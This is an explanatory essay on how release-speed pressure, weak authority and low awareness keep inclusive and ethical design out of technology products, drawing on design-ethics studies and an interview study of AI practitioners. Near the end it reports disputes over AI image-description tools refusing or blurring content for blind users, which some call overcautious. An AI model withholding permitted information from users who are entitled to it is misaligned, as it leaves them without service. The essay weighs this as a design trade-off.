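# Pressure to ship quickly as a barrier to inclusive design and ethics in technology companies

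## What shipping quickly means and what ethical guidelines ask of a product team

Many technology companies that publish principles on ethical and inclusive design release products that fall short of them. Designers, product managers and ethics staff often attribute this to pressure to ship quickly. Shipping means releasing a product or a change to users, which a large company may do dozens of times a week. Pressure to ship is a plausible explanation because research and testing take time, but a complete explanation would also identify who set the release date, what the team had to finish before it, and what the principles required.

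### Inclusive design, accessibility, ethical design and responsible AI

Inclusive design means designing for the full range of people who may use a product, including those whom designers usually leave out, such as disabled people. Accessibility is narrower and concerns whether disabled people can use the product. Teams often check it against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a set of testable criteria published at three levels (A, AA and AAA) by the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body. British public-sector websites and apps must by law meet level AA of version 2.2, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Building accessible services*. Many private companies have had comparable duties under the European Accessibility Act since 2025.

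Ethical design concerns whether a product serves its users' interests or works against them. The best-known violations are dark patterns, which Gorichanaz (2025) describes in *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* as deceptive, manipulative or coercive tactics that put the business's interests above the user's. Responsible AI is the work companies do on the fairness, safety, transparency and social effects of AI products.

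An invented example shows how the terms differ. A payments app asks new customers to take a selfie, which software compares with their passport photograph. A blind customer faces an accessibility problem if her screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud) doesn't help her centre her face. Excluding a customer because he has no passport is a failure of inclusive design, even if he has no disability. If a pre-ticked box lets the company keep the selfie for advertising, the design is unethical even if everyone can operate it. And if the face-matching model rejects dark-skinned customers more often than light-skinned ones, that is a responsible AI problem, which improving the app's buttons will not fix.

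### One feature from idea to release

The selfie check begins as a task in the backlog, a product team's ranked list of unfinished work. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020), the official description of a widely used method for organising software work, gives the ranking to a single "product owner". Anyone who wants a different order has to convince that person. An accessibility specialist can therefore add a task but cannot rank it above the next feature.

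Targets shape how a team ranks its backlog. Google has used "objectives and key results" since 1999 (Klau, 2012, *How Google sets goals*), and staff draft them for each quarter. Bain & Company, a consultancy that favours the method, describes teams that each have their own targets and design their backlogs to meet them. If the payments team's target for the quarter is the number of new customers who finish signing up, the selfie check goes near the top of the backlog, and a second route for people without passports goes near the bottom unless a great many people turn out to need it.

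User research should happen before building starts. The *Product Development Flow* in the published handbook of GitLab, which makes software-development tools, has product managers and designers working at least two months ahead of the engineers, so that the engineers always have a tested idea to build. Teams may shorten or skip the research when they are confident that they understand the problem. This is sensible for a bug fix but riskier for a selfie check, because a team that has never watched a blind person use a phone camera can still be entirely confident that it understands the problem. GitLab also expects a proposed feature to improve at least one of its performance measures, and teams must justify any exception.

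The team usually starts by building a minimum viable product, the least developed version it is willing to release to learn from users. As a rule of thumb, Ries (2009), in *Building the Minimum Viable Product*, tells founders to halve the version they have in mind three times, which leaves one-eighth of it. In the payments app, the first cut would probably remove the route for people without passports.

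Engineers then work in sprints, fixed periods that Schwaber and Sutherland cap at one month and that teams often set at two weeks. Scrum has a safeguard at this stage that could help accessibility. Each team keeps a "definition of done", a written list of quality measures, and may not release an item that fails them, however close the deadline. Teams therefore don't have to prioritise the requirements on that list against other work in the backlog. The definition in GitLab's *Merge requests workflow* covers tests, security, performance and documentation. It does not name accessibility, although it includes an instruction to use the company's shared design components and a reference to a further checklist. One GitLab team's own definition, in GitLab's *New Diffs*, includes minimum accessibility metrics.

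Some accessibility checks fit easily inside a sprint. An engineer can check page titles and link text in minutes, as the British government's guide *Doing a basic accessibility check if you can't do a detailed one* suggests, and GitLab asks its engineers to try new components with a keyboard and a screen reader. Automated tools also help, but LexDis' *Introduction to auditing* gives the example of a tool that can spot a missing image description but cannot judge whether a description is good. A person has to judge that, and a full audit is slow. Britain's Department for Education tells its teams to audit production-quality code, never a prototype, and to leave time afterwards for fixes and possibly redesign. In tempertemper's *Accessibility audits*, one consultant who sells audits quotes four to six weeks, or two to three sprints. The most thorough check can therefore start only when the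 feature is nearly finished, which is when a delay hurts the team most.

Ethics review is also harder to do late in a project. The team must collect photographs of many kinds of people before it can test whether the face-matching model treats them equally. The decision to use face matching at all is easiest to change while the feature is still being sketched. A reviewer who joins in the last week may be able to ask for little more than a clearer warning.

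The last step is the launch review, which a product must pass or be exempted from before release. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes reviews held days to weeks before a launch, at a company that sometimes made 70 launches in a week. The reviewers looked for technical failure, and Google rewarded them for putting reliability first. Engineers tended to sidestep any process that seemed burdensome, especially when the team was already in "crunch mode", so Google gave low-risk launches a much shorter checklist. It also wanted a reason for every question on the list, ideally a past launch disaster. By that standard, it would be hard to justify a question about a harm that has not yet caused a disaster.

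The requirements of a release standard can also stay undecided for a long time. In July 2026, 13 of the 16 criteria that GitLab listed for publicly available features were placeholders marked "TODO", each still needing a responsible person. These included the requirements for both user experience and security, so design does not appear to have been singled out. GitLab's *Add three-tiered accessibility criteria to feature dev flow* is a staff proposal to set accessibility tests for each stage of release, but the July lists did not include them.

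### The case for speed

Ries presents the minimum viable product as a way to avoid two bad habits. One startup spends five years secretly building what it believes customers want, then finds that they don't want it. Another releases whatever it has and does what customers say, but "if you show a product to three customers, you get 30 opinions". A small, early release lets the team learn from how people use a real product before spending much money on a wrong guess.

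Quick releases can also limit the harm from failures. Schwaber and Sutherland recommend shorter sprints partly because each one risks less money and effort. Google's engineers often release a change to 1 to 10 per cent of users, monitor the results, and withdraw it at once if something breaks. They can repair a fault in Gmail within hours or days. A company that releases once a year may leave users with the same fault, including one that shuts out disabled people, until the next version.

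Good design also involves iteration. Gorichanaz traces human-centred design, which starts from people's needs and abilities, to a 1985 paper by Gould and Lewis. Their three principles were an early focus on users, empirical measurement and iterative improvement. A team that releases small changes and measures the results is arguably doing much of what they asked.

Companies also ship quickly because of pressure from competitors and investors. Generative AI startups raised $14.1 billion in the first half of 2023, Gorichanaz reports, more than in all of 2022, while Microsoft planned to add AI to all of its products. Meyer (2023), in *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things*, describes Google hurrying to answer ChatGPT with a public demonstration of its chatbot Bard. The chatbot made factual errors, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell as a result.

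The argument for speed is strongest where a team can undo its mistakes and the people harmed by them can complain. Ries counts on early adopters, who forgive missing features because they see where the product is going. The blind customer at the selfie screen cannot get past it, however forgiving she is. She leaves, and the team learns from the customers who stayed. Ries calls silence the worst response to a new product because it means that nobody cares, but in the data it looks the same as the silence of people who could not get in.

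### "Move fast and break things"

The slogan for this way of working, "Move fast and break things", was Facebook's internal motto from 2009 to 2014, according to Social Media Today. In *Facebook IPO*, his letter to investors before the company went public, Zuckerberg (2012) wrote that growing companies slow down because they fear mistakes more than lost opportunities. If you never break anything, he wrote, you are probably not moving fast enough. The office walls displayed the words "Done is better than perfect".

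Engineers understood the motto more narrowly than the public later did. In *Safer, Not Later* (2023), a programmer who thinks the motto is terrible advice for life in general argues that to engineers it meant roughly the same as the duller one that replaced it. In *Stable Infra*, Andrew Bosworth gives an example from his work on Facebook's Messenger app in 2011. The team did not worry much about crashes, because it could fix them, but when a message vanished without explanation, it stopped work on new features until it knew why. Even at Facebook, then, a product team would halt for a fault it judged serious, in this case because lost messages destroyed users' confidence in the service.

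In 2014 Zuckerberg changed the motto to "move fast with stable infrastructure", for reasons that had little to do with ethics. *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things* (Hoffmann, 2014) quotes him as saying that breaking things "wasn't helping us to move faster", because engineers had to slow down to fix the bugs. He also wanted outside developers to be able to rely on Facebook when they built their own apps, according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Facebook Doesn't 'Move Fast And Break Things' Anymore*. "Move fast" returned to the company's values in 2022, according to Meyer, and in August 2026 Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still promised on its careers page to "build and learn faster than anyone else".

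### What a guideline asks for and what it leaves open

The same careers page lists principles as well as values, and they are typical of the genre. Meta undertakes to make technology "accessible to everyone", to keep people safe and to prevent harm. A product team could hardly object to these aims, but would find it hard to plan a sprint around them. "Accessible" could mean that a blind person can use the product or that it is free. Meta adds that advertising keeps its services free, which suggests at least partly the second meaning. The principle doesn't specify a standard, a date or who may hold back a release that fails. The value about speed, that staff should not leave until next week what they could do today, is much closer to an instruction.

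A careers page is only a summary, and a company may keep stricter rules elsewhere, but the pattern extends beyond Meta. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, a study of AI ethics staff, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) note that high-level AI principles rarely come with concrete commitments or clear means of enforcement. WCAG, by contrast, is specific enough that two testers can check the same page and mostly agree on whether it passes, whereas they could disagree at length about whether a product prevents harm.

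### The gap, decoupling and deception

The principles-to-practice gap is the difference between a company's ethical guidelines and what its products do. GitLab provides a small, well-documented example. Its mission is that everyone can contribute, and GitLab's *Accessibility* describes a team that follows WCAG and works through a backlog of known problems. In September 2025, testers still found parts of some menus that keyboard users could not reach, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *GitLab Accessibility and Usability Information*.

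Such a gap may just be unfinished work. Decoupling is a more serious charge. It means that an organisation adopts policies or structures that do not change what it does. The idea comes from sociologists who study how organisations respond to outside pressure. Ahlawat and colleagues explain that when a demand from regulators, customers or the press conflicts with how a company likes to work, the company can adopt the policy, appoint the staff and carry on as before. The appointments make it look respectable whether or not any product changes.

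None of this requires anyone to lie, because employees of a large company that keeps poor track of results may sincerely believe that it has changed. If the payments company publishes a fairness principle and hires two specialists who cannot delay a release, its principle is decoupled from its product, though its chief executive may be sincerely proud of both. Executives are deceiving the public if they announce that the model works equally well for everybody after seeing figures showing that it rejects dark-skinned customers more often. Critics tend to call both cases "ethics washing". Telling them apart requires evidence of what people knew, which a faulty product alone does not provide.

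### Four explanations

If lack of time causes the gap, the same payments team would test the selfie check properly given a later release date. If the team lacks knowledge, it would spend the extra weeks on something else, because nobody in it can use a screen reader or thinks to compare error rates by skin colour. Training might help in that case. A specialist who lacks authority may have found the fault and have time to fix it, but be unable to get the fix ranked above the next feature. In other cases, the product owner could put the fix first but has no reason to, because the quarterly target is based on completed sign-ups. The company would then have to change what it rewards.

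These causes are hard to separate. Ahlawat and colleagues found ethics staff who lacked authority over products, depended on the support of senior leaders, and clashed with product teams over both goals and timelines. Someone also chooses the release date, often to meet a target, so a shortage of time can itself result from authority and incentives. Interviews supply much of the evidence, but they are also weak here because "we ran out of time" blames nobody and is therefore easy to tell a manager or a researcher.

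## Ten design leaders in Sweden and the gap they describe

Two works from 2025 on AI and neurodivergence (which includes autism and ADHD) cite a study of Swedish design leaders as evidence that pressure to deliver quickly keeps ethics out of products. But the study's abstract describes lack of awareness as a main problem, and a longer schedule would fix only the time pressure.

For *Doing Good Business?* (2024), Lindberg, Rossitto and colleagues held co-design workshops with ten design leaders, people who manage other designers and shape how they work. Participants in such workshops work through a problem together and sketch possible solutions. The leaders came from several fields of design, according to Öz, Dindler and Lindberg's review of 47 studies, *The Turn to Practice in Design Ethics* (2025). Lindberg has more than 20 years' experience as a designer and degrees in business administration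 and philosophy.

### What the leaders proposed

One of the leaders' remedies was to raise ethics in design critiques, the meetings where designers show colleagues unfinished work and ask for comments. In the invented payments company, someone would ask what happens to a customer without a passport at the same meeting where they discuss whether a button is too small. This takes little extra time because the meeting is already scheduled, and it happens early enough for the answer to change the design. Older fieldwork by Shilton and Anderson (2017), summarised by Öz and colleagues, offers some support. In three ethnographic cases, they found that open conversation and consensus-building worked better than enforcing rules from outside the team. But the designer would still have to convince the product owner, who may not have been at the meeting.

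The leaders also wanted to change portfolio reviews, the part of a job interview where designers present past projects. If interviewers asked whom a design had left out, candidates would have a career reason to think about it beforehand. This would change what the profession rewards, but slowly, because it affects only people looking for a job. It may also favour applicants who talk well about ethics over those whose last employer never let them apply it in their work.

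Their other main remedy in *Doing Good Business?* was to give business reasons for ethics. *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* (2026), a position paper, also argues that companies will keep ignoring responsible design as long as its advocates ignore business value. It recommends generating several designs before committing to one, in the hope that some will earn as much as the obvious choice with less risk. The payments team might find that checking a customer's identity through her existing bank signs up as many people as the selfie does, and also lets in those without passports.

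This works when such a design exists. The same position paper attributes dark patterns to their direct effect on key financial measures. Where the harmful version earns more, an accurate business case will support it, and a designer who has taught her managers to judge ethics by revenue is in a weak position to object.

None of these remedies would change a release date. If the ten leaders had thought lack of time was the main obstacle, we would expect them to ask for more time, or for a rule allowing designers to delay a release. But their proposals are suggestive evidence at best. Design leaders run critiques and hire designers but often don't set release dates, so they may have proposed what they could do immediately rather than what would help most.

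The design brief that came out of the research also treats awareness as the problem. A brief normally sets out a problem for a team to explore before looking for solutions. Lindberg publishes one called *Sparking Conversations*, which is very probably the brief from the leaders' study. Its question is "How might we raise awareness of ethically responsible design?" A team that starts from that question is unlikely to end up asking for more time.

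### The citation for delivery pressure

In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) studied the people who build chatbots, robots and other human-like AI. In their review of earlier work, they write that the design leaders recognised that inclusive design was important but faced "pressure to deliver products quickly", which opened a gap between their ethical guidelines and their real projects. They cover this in one sentence, without quoting a leader or giving a page number. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) contains almost the same sentence, so the two papers provide only one reading of the study.

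That reading may well be accurate. Ten managers discussing obstacles at work would very likely mention deadlines, and the same team can lack both time and awareness. But it is unclear from the sentence how many leaders spoke about time, or whether any of them thought it mattered most. The sentence also shifts the subject a little, because Lindberg's research is about ethics in general. Stockholm University's *Design Ethics in Practice*, the page for her doctoral project, lists exclusion beside screen addiction, privacy and overconsumption. A leader who complained that deadlines leave too little time for ethics may have been thinking about any of these.

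Lindberg's thesis, whose abstract appears in Stockholm University's *Thesis defence* (2024), covers the leaders' workshops and her other studies. She found that practitioners were generally unfamiliar with ethics and often more concerned with business metrics. They were unclear about who was responsible for ethics, and could see it as somebody else's problem or simply as "boring". The abstract does not mention deadlines.

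The abstract mentions billable hours, the hours a consultancy can charge to a client, as one of the metrics that concerned designers more than ethics did. If no client has agreed to pay for an hour spent on ethics, a designer is under pressure to spend that hour on something else. Postponing the release would not help, because somebody would have to pay for the extra hours too. The other metric in the abstract, the bounce rate, is the share of visitors who leave a website after seeing one page.

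The leaders probably discussed delivery pressure as an obstacle, but the researchers emphasised lack of awareness. The summaries do not show how the leaders would have ranked the two. A company should not rely on this study to justify a longer schedule.

Rizvi and colleagues' own results fit the awareness explanation better than they fit the sentence about deadlines. Of their 16 participants, 12 believed their work would not affect how users or later researchers see human communication, although they were building machines meant to communicate like humans. Some saw ethical concerns as the responsibility of other people, such as the product team. One explained, "We are [machine learning] people, not HCI people", referring to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. A participant who had considered blind users had a blind relative.

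Participants also talked about authority and priorities. One had to "push" for accessibility at a company that was weak in it, and had had more freedom on university projects. Another, whose organisation had established accessibility standards, reported more support. Many participants told Rizvi and colleagues that their organisations put technical features ahead of user experience. It is not clear that more time would have changed this priority.

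### Ten months in a design studio

Lindberg's group had first studied designers lower down the hierarchy. For *Design Ethics in Practice – Points of Departure* (2021), Lindberg, Karlström and Männikkö Barbutiu interviewed practitioners and used visual material to start conversations about ethics, which many find hard to discuss. Öz and colleagues list it among several studies in which practitioners found that academic frameworks did not translate into steps they could fit into their work. According to Stockholm University, designers say they ignore the research because it doesn't match how things work in practice.

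Some of this could be a complaint about time. A method that takes two days is of little use to someone in a two-week sprint. Part of it is probably a complaint about quality, since a list of abstract values doesn't help a designer choose between two sign-up screens, even if she has plenty of time. The two complaints need different fixes, because shortening a bad method won't make it useful.

The group then tried to produce something designers would use. *Cultivating ethics with professional designers* (Lindberg, Karlström and Männikkö Barbutiu, 2023) describes how they formed a team with practitioners at a digital design studio and spent ten months creating activities and materials to make the studio's designers more alert to ethics. Their main finding was that the presentation had to be appealing to engage designers at all. They wanted to get beyond "tick-box exercises", which is understandable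 because some people in the trade find the subject boring.

A studio that gives its staff ten months to work with ethics researchers is unlikely to have the tightest deadlines or the least concerned managers. The project's reported findings also concern engagement rather than changes to products. Designers can enjoy a well-made workshop and still release what they would have released anyway, which would be another example of decoupling.

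Lindberg acknowledges this limit in *The design ethics workshop*, writing that the workshop won't solve anything by itself. Her format, published as an early draft, asks a team to map its ethical problems, rank them and imagine solutions together. It produces "seedlings", which need an action plan, someone responsible and later follow-up. This further work begins to compete with the backlog, so a programme that starts by raising awareness soon needs time and authority as well. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026), which draws on 70 workshops, reports that teams under delivery pressure tended to postpone even taking part.

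According to Stockholm University, Lindberg has since been developing Collective Matters, a community of designers, technologists and academics, with Christian Dindler of Aarhus University. They want to learn how to make ethics a lasting part of the design process, which a single workshop can't do.

### Consultancies and their clients

For *Engagements and Articulations of Ethics in Design Practice*, Dindler and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 design practitioners at consultancies, when few academic papers on design ethics dealt with commercial practice. The practitioners relied on ad hoc dialogue, discussing an ethical problem when one of them happened to notice it. They also had to satisfy clients whose agendas could conflict with their own.

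Ad hoc talk needs no form or committee, and it is about the actual screen in front of the people talking. But it depends on somebody noticing the problem and having time to mention it, so it is likely to fail first in a team that is uninformed and busy. The design leaders' proposal to raise ethics at every critique would at least give the conversation a regular slot.

In the consultancy study, as Öz and colleagues describe it, many practitioners also struggled to define ethics and fell back on related terms such as privacy or sustainability. This is a commercial problem as well as a philosophical one. A consultant can put "test the sign-up process with ten screen-reader users" in a proposal with a price beside it, but "ethics" would be harder to charge for and easier for the client to remove.

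Consultants face a different pressure from in-house teams because the client typically chooses the release date, approves the budget and owns the finished product. A consultant can advise against a pre-ticked advertising box, but if she refuses to design it, the client may hire someone who will. The case for releasing early and fixing mistakes later is also much weaker for consultants, who may have moved on to another client and lost touch with the product by then.

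More time would help a consultancy only if the client paid for it and wanted the result. A client who deliberately asked for a dark pattern would not want extra time spent removing it. Consultancies therefore provide some of the clearest examples of designers who know what is wrong but lack the authority to change it.

### Three designers observed at work

In *Ethical Mediation in UX Practice*, Gray and Chivukula (2019) interviewed and observed three UX practitioners, who plan a user's experience of a product. The observations add to what interviews and workshops can collect, which is what people say about their work. The paper's central idea, ethical mediation, is how a designer facing an ethical question copes with several influences at once, such as the organisation's practices, the designer's own principles and the particular features of a project.

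They drew on activity theory, an approach from psychology for studying what people do in the context of their tools, rules and colleagues. On this account, a designer's principles don't lead directly to an ethical product. Two people with the same principles may design different sign-up screens because one has a manager who welcomes objections and the other has learned to keep quiet. The same person may also behave differently after changing jobs.

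It is hard to choose between lack of time and lack of awareness as the explanation, because designers can respond differently to the same tight deadline. One could ask for a delay, another could knowingly drop the route for people without passports, and a third could drop it without realising that anyone needed it. Only a stubborn product owner would have refused the first designer's request, whereas the third designer needed to know that some people relied on that route. Design leaders who blame awareness and designers who blame deadlines may therefore be describing the same release.

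Observation has an advantage here because people are bad at reporting their own habits, but it is slow. Chivukula's *Ethics in HCI Practice* reports that the researchers watched each of the three practitioners in two or three sessions of two to four hours, or four to twelve hours per person. A two-week sprint contains roughly 80 working hours, so the observation covered at most about 15 per cent of one sprint, and a single sprint rarely takes a feature from first sketch to release. Three cases observed on this scale can establish that several influences interact, but not which one usually dominates.

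### What small groups of volunteers can show

Small samples are more useful for finding obstacles than for ranking them. If one in five design leaders would name a certain obstacle when asked, the chance that nobody in a random group of ten names it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. In a group of three, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Ten people are therefore enough to discover most common obstacles.

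Ranking the barriers would require far more than ten people. If six of ten randomly chosen leaders named awareness and four named deadlines (invented figures), the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent for awareness and from 12 to 74 per cent for deadlines. These ranges overlap so much that the order of the two means almost nothing.

These calculations also make the studies look more reliable than they are, because nobody picked the participants at random. People who give up working hours to discuss ethics are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. They are likely to notice that difference, which may be one reason a group of them would name lack of awareness. The designers with the tightest deadlines are the least able to attend. Öz and colleagues list time constraints, economic pressure and confidentiality among the difficulties of doing research inside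 companies, so the pressure under study also affects who takes part. Workshop participants also hear each other, so once a respected colleague has blamed lack of awareness, the next nine opinions are no longer independent.

Recruitment can bias a sample the other way. A Stanford University call for interviewees invites product practitioners and technology leaders who have "faced trade-offs between speed, business, and responsibility" to an hour-long online conversation. People who respond will tend to have such a trade-off to describe. Researchers could learn a good deal from the interviews about how these trade-offs arise, but very little about how often they occur. Rizvi and colleagues were more careful and left the phrase "human-like" out of their recruitment to avoid influencing who volunteered, though they too relied partly on referrals and social media.

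It's also unclear how widely the findings apply. Most of the 47 studies that Öz and colleagues reviewed do not state where the research took place. This matters because a designer's willingness to resist a deadline plausibly depends on how easily her employer can dismiss her, which varies a great deal between countries. Participants in different studies may also have meant different things by "ethics", since some researchers, including Gray and Chivukula, left the term undefined to learn how designers would define it.

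The most serious weakness is that few researchers follow the same people over time. In the review, 62 per cent of the studies collected data from each participant once, 30 per cent held repeated sessions, usually with different people, and only 8 per cent followed the same participants over a long period. A designer interviewed once can say that she ran out of time, and she may be right, but to check, a researcher would have to see what the same team does with a looser deadline. Gorichanaz's ranking study goes further than most by having UX professionals weigh the obstacles against one another.

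Accessibility is largely missing here because Öz and colleagues excluded papers focused on inclusivity or accessibility to keep their review manageable. The omission matters for any claim about speed, because a team that says it had no time for accessibility can usually point to the tests it skipped, while a team that says it had no time for ethics may not have known what the work would have been.

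## Disability inclusion in the AI products of one large software company

Large technology companies have publicly committed themselves to accessibility for more than a decade, as Marathe and Piper (2025) point out. In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) examined what happened to such a commitment at one company that was adding generative AI (which produces text, images or speech) to its products. They interviewed 25 people who worked on AI there. Several described when disabled users dropped out of a project, which makes their accounts more useful than general complaints about deadlines.

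### The practitioners and their employer

The researchers advertised the study in the company's general and accessibility email discussion groups and received 81 completed screening forms. They chose 25 people who had a range of jobs and worked on a range of products. The largest groups were six data scientists, five product managers and four safety analysts, who look for harms in AI products. Twelve of the 25 had worked on accessibility before, and seven identified as disabled.

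In hour-long interviews, each person described one to three projects, including the problems that came up and how they ended. This method, called the critical incident technique, collects accounts of specific events, which are harder to embellish than opinions.

All six authors worked at the company, which they don't name, though the paper's byline lists five of them at Google. As insiders, they could follow references to internal processes that would have puzzled an outsider. They may also have heard less criticism, since staff can be guarded with a fellow employee. But at least one volunteer, a safety analyst, said she had signed up to make clear "that we need to do better here". The researchers usually spoke to only one member of a team, so no teammate could confirm or dispute that person's account.

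### Missing captions and missing experts

A UX manager described a voice product that still had no captions, although the company's accessibility rules required them. Her colleagues panicked about how to add them. Moharana and colleagues attribute such oversights to aggressive launch schedules or gaps in staffing. The manager blamed staffing, because the team had no accessibility representative to remind everyone of the requirement. A later launch would have given the engineers more time to add captions, but if she was right, they might still have noticed the omission just as late. The paper does not say whether the product shipped without captions.

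Other features failed people whom the designers had apparently not considered. A researcher taking a sign language class by video call had to turn off the feature that crops the picture around the speaker's face, because it cropped out the hands. A data scientist found some unintelligible speech recordings, which a colleague thought probably came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this or had a plan for such data, so the data scientist left the recordings out, and the analysis could describe only people whose speech was easy to process.

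Every employee had received some training on supporting disabled users, but a research manager estimated that 80 per cent of his project team knew nothing about accessibility. A team can manage without that knowledge if it knows whom to ask, but reorganisations had scattered the company's experts. The UX manager had found a specialist on a related project who seemed able to help, until a reorganisation and layoffs ended the arrangement. A product manager remembered a central accessibility team with office hours and a contact link, which the company had since replaced with tools and templates. Templates are cheaper than experts, but a team will look for a template only if it recognises that it has a problem.

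The layoffs and reorganisations add to time pressure, even though they were decisions about staffing and not release dates, because a team that has lost its expert must spend part of the same schedule learning what the expert knew.

### Two disabled people in a study of 20

Another UX manager said that the company aimed for about 10 per cent of research participants to be people who identified as disabled. This is a little below disabled people's share of the United States population, which was 12.6 per cent in 2015 according to census figures cited in *How Accessibility Practitioners Promote the Creation of Accessible Products in Large Companies* (Azenkot, Hanley and Baker, 2021).

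But proportional recruitment is a poor way to learn about a group whose members have very different needs. If, hypothetically, one in ten disabled recruits used a screen reader, a team that recruited two disabled people would have only a 19 per cent chance of including a screen-reader user (1 − 0.9²). To find out whether blind people can use a product, a team has to recruit blind people deliberately. That takes time and money, and a UX researcher said that teams had to justify including participants whom the company regarded as "niche".

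AI products can require even more specific recruitment. When an image generator produced poor pictures of people with limb differences, the team wanted to consult people with prosthetic limbs. The company's standard screening questions were too general to identify them. The team considered recruiting colleagues but could not find a suitable group.

### The study that never ran

The same UX researcher had tried this kind of deliberate recruitment several years before the interviews. The researcher's team wanted to study how employees who used assistive technology, such as screen readers, experienced the company's internal IT support. The study first had to pass a long approval process. By the time that ended, the team had "bigger more important priorities", and nobody did the research.

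The company had good reasons for caution. Its legal and review processes governed how researchers collected, shared and stored personal data, and an employee who joins a study of assistive technology may be telling the employer about a disability for the first time. Yet these employees lost a chance to improve a service they depended on. The team wanted to do the research, the reviewers presumably thought they were protecting participants, and nobody in the account set out to exclude these employees.

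Suppose, for example, that a team will finalize its plans in eight weeks and a study takes four. If approval takes two weeks for most participants, their results arrive in week six. If it takes six weeks for disabled participants, their results arrive in week ten, after the team has decided. The extra protection for disabled participants therefore excludes them from the research when the schedule is tight. Giving the team two more weeks or shortening the review by two weeks would solve the problem. The UX researcher gave no actual durations, so it is unclear whether the review was unreasonably slow or the team unreasonably impatient.

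Moharana and colleagues write that approval often took longer than product groups could pause, although they recount only this case in detail. It concerned an internal service, probably before the company's rush into generative AI. It is still an important exception to the usual complaint that companies skip checks in order to ship, because disabled people lost out when a team did not skip the check. Anyone who proposes another mandatory review should ask how long it will take and whether it will take longer for research with disabled people. A company could approve a standard method in advance and keep a list of disabled volunteers who have already consented, so that a team in a hurry could start at once. The paper contains no test of this arrangement.

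### Who pays for a fix

The research manager said that in every AI accessibility project he had worked on in recent years, the question of who would pay for the user study, the data and the staff kept coming up. He thought teams should budget for these at the start, "instead of thinking that somebody else is going to pick up the tab".

The UX manager's software team had such a dispute with a hardware team. Each thought the other should fix an accessibility problem, which she compared to a "hot potato". Both positions can be reasonable, because when a phone runs an app that relies on an AI model, engineers may be able to fix an accessibility fault in more than one of the three. The team that agrees to fix it loses time it had planned to spend on its own features. Tight schedules make teams more reluctant to volunteer, but a longer schedule could just prolong the argument. Someone needs the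 authority to assign the work, which ethics staff typically lack.

Generative AI adds more parties to the argument over who is responsible. One data scientist's team built an application on another team's model and delivered it to outside customers. The data scientist did not know whether their own team, the model's team or the customers would be responsible if the model's pictures over-represented some groups.

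### Two reviews and the problems between them

The company expected its AI products to meet two sets of launch requirements.

| | Accessibility | Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|
| History | In place for many years | Introduced more recently |
| Who checks | Usually the product team | Usually a central team |
| Type of rule | Detailed criteria for screens and apps, similar to WCAG | General guidelines that need interpretation |
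| Updates | At regular intervals | Rapid, with changes under way during the interviews |

Senior leaders could grant exemptions from either the accessibility review or the responsible AI review. Practitioners were often unsure which review applied to a problem, and the company generally had no process for deciding. Missing captions clearly belonged to the accessibility review, but stereotypes were harder to place. For example, when the research manager asked an image generator for a disabled person, he got an angry old man in a wheelchair. The accessibility criteria were mostly about whether people could operate a product. Responsible AI reviewers considered stereotypes, but they concentrated on race and gender, and sometimes age and nationality.

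One safety analyst said that testers covered gender, race and religion but "never focused on disability". Another asked a team working on detecting people in images whether it had checked accuracy for people with bodily differences, as it had for different skin tones and ages. The team seemed confused. A researcher who suggested testing for disability stereotypes found that partner teams usually ignored the idea or dropped it, sometimes citing a lack of resources. These teams found the resources to test for race and gender, so while limited resources can explain why they dropped some tests, the choice to drop disability first reflects their priorities.

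Responsible AI reviewers could also miss ordinary accessibility faults. The safety analyst who had volunteered in order to call for improvement recalled launches in which reviewers did not tell teams to make sure the product worked with a screen reader. She said reviewers raised an accessibility problem if it was "particularly salient", but admitted there was no clear line for when to do so.

Since then, researchers have shown how reviewers might test images for disability stereotypes. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) converts safety guidelines for particular communities into questions about a picture, such as whether it gives a woman with dwarfism a beard or puts her in a magical setting. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), community members rate the pictures. The researchers first tried to filter out offensive images, including ones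 that put a blindfold on a blind person, and allowed up to ten attempts per prompt to get an acceptable one.

A research engineer at the company discovered that an early model over-represented wheelchair users and people with cerebral palsy, and traced this to particular training data. He never tried to change it, because doing so would have been complicated.

### Image descriptions that a safety rule would block

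In one case, the accessibility requirements conflicted with the responsible AI requirements. A team wanted to launch a feature that would let blind and low-vision people ask an AI model questions about an image. The responsible AI policy called for a safety classifier, a program that blocks inappropriate material such as pornography. The classifier would stop a blind person from getting a description of an explicit picture that a sighted person could see. A safety analyst thought the company should go against the policy for this feature because the result was not accessible. The paper does not report what the company decided.

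The analyst's argument is strong when the picture is already on the user's screen, since the block then withholds information only from people who cannot see it. A classifier might also mistakenly block the description of a medical photograph that a blind person urgently needs to understand. But the company's own model writes each description as new text, and it could invent sexual details or describe an image of abuse. The company is more directly responsible for that text than for a picture somebody else put online. Plain descriptions for adults who ask for them might satisfy both sides, if a team close to launch were willing to do the extra design work.

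A similar dispute took place in public over Be My AI, an image-description tool for blind people that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. During testing, OpenAI's system sometimes blurred faces or left them out of descriptions for privacy reasons. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* acknowledges that users wanted faces described too, but cites differing national and international laws. Redmond describes furious arguments in Facebook groups, where some people blamed Be My Eyes. Much like the product teams that Moharana and colleagues interviewed, the company was making users' case to a supplier whose model it did not control.

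Blind people also disagreed with one another. By September 2023 the tool was describing faces again, and contributors to AppleVis (2023), a website for blind users of Apple devices, were debating its refusal to describe explicit images. One considered the refusal a small fault in a tool that was better than anything before it. Another complained that the companies were treating users like children. A reviewer who consulted one or two blind colleagues could easily have heard only one of these opinions.

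### How staff filled the gaps

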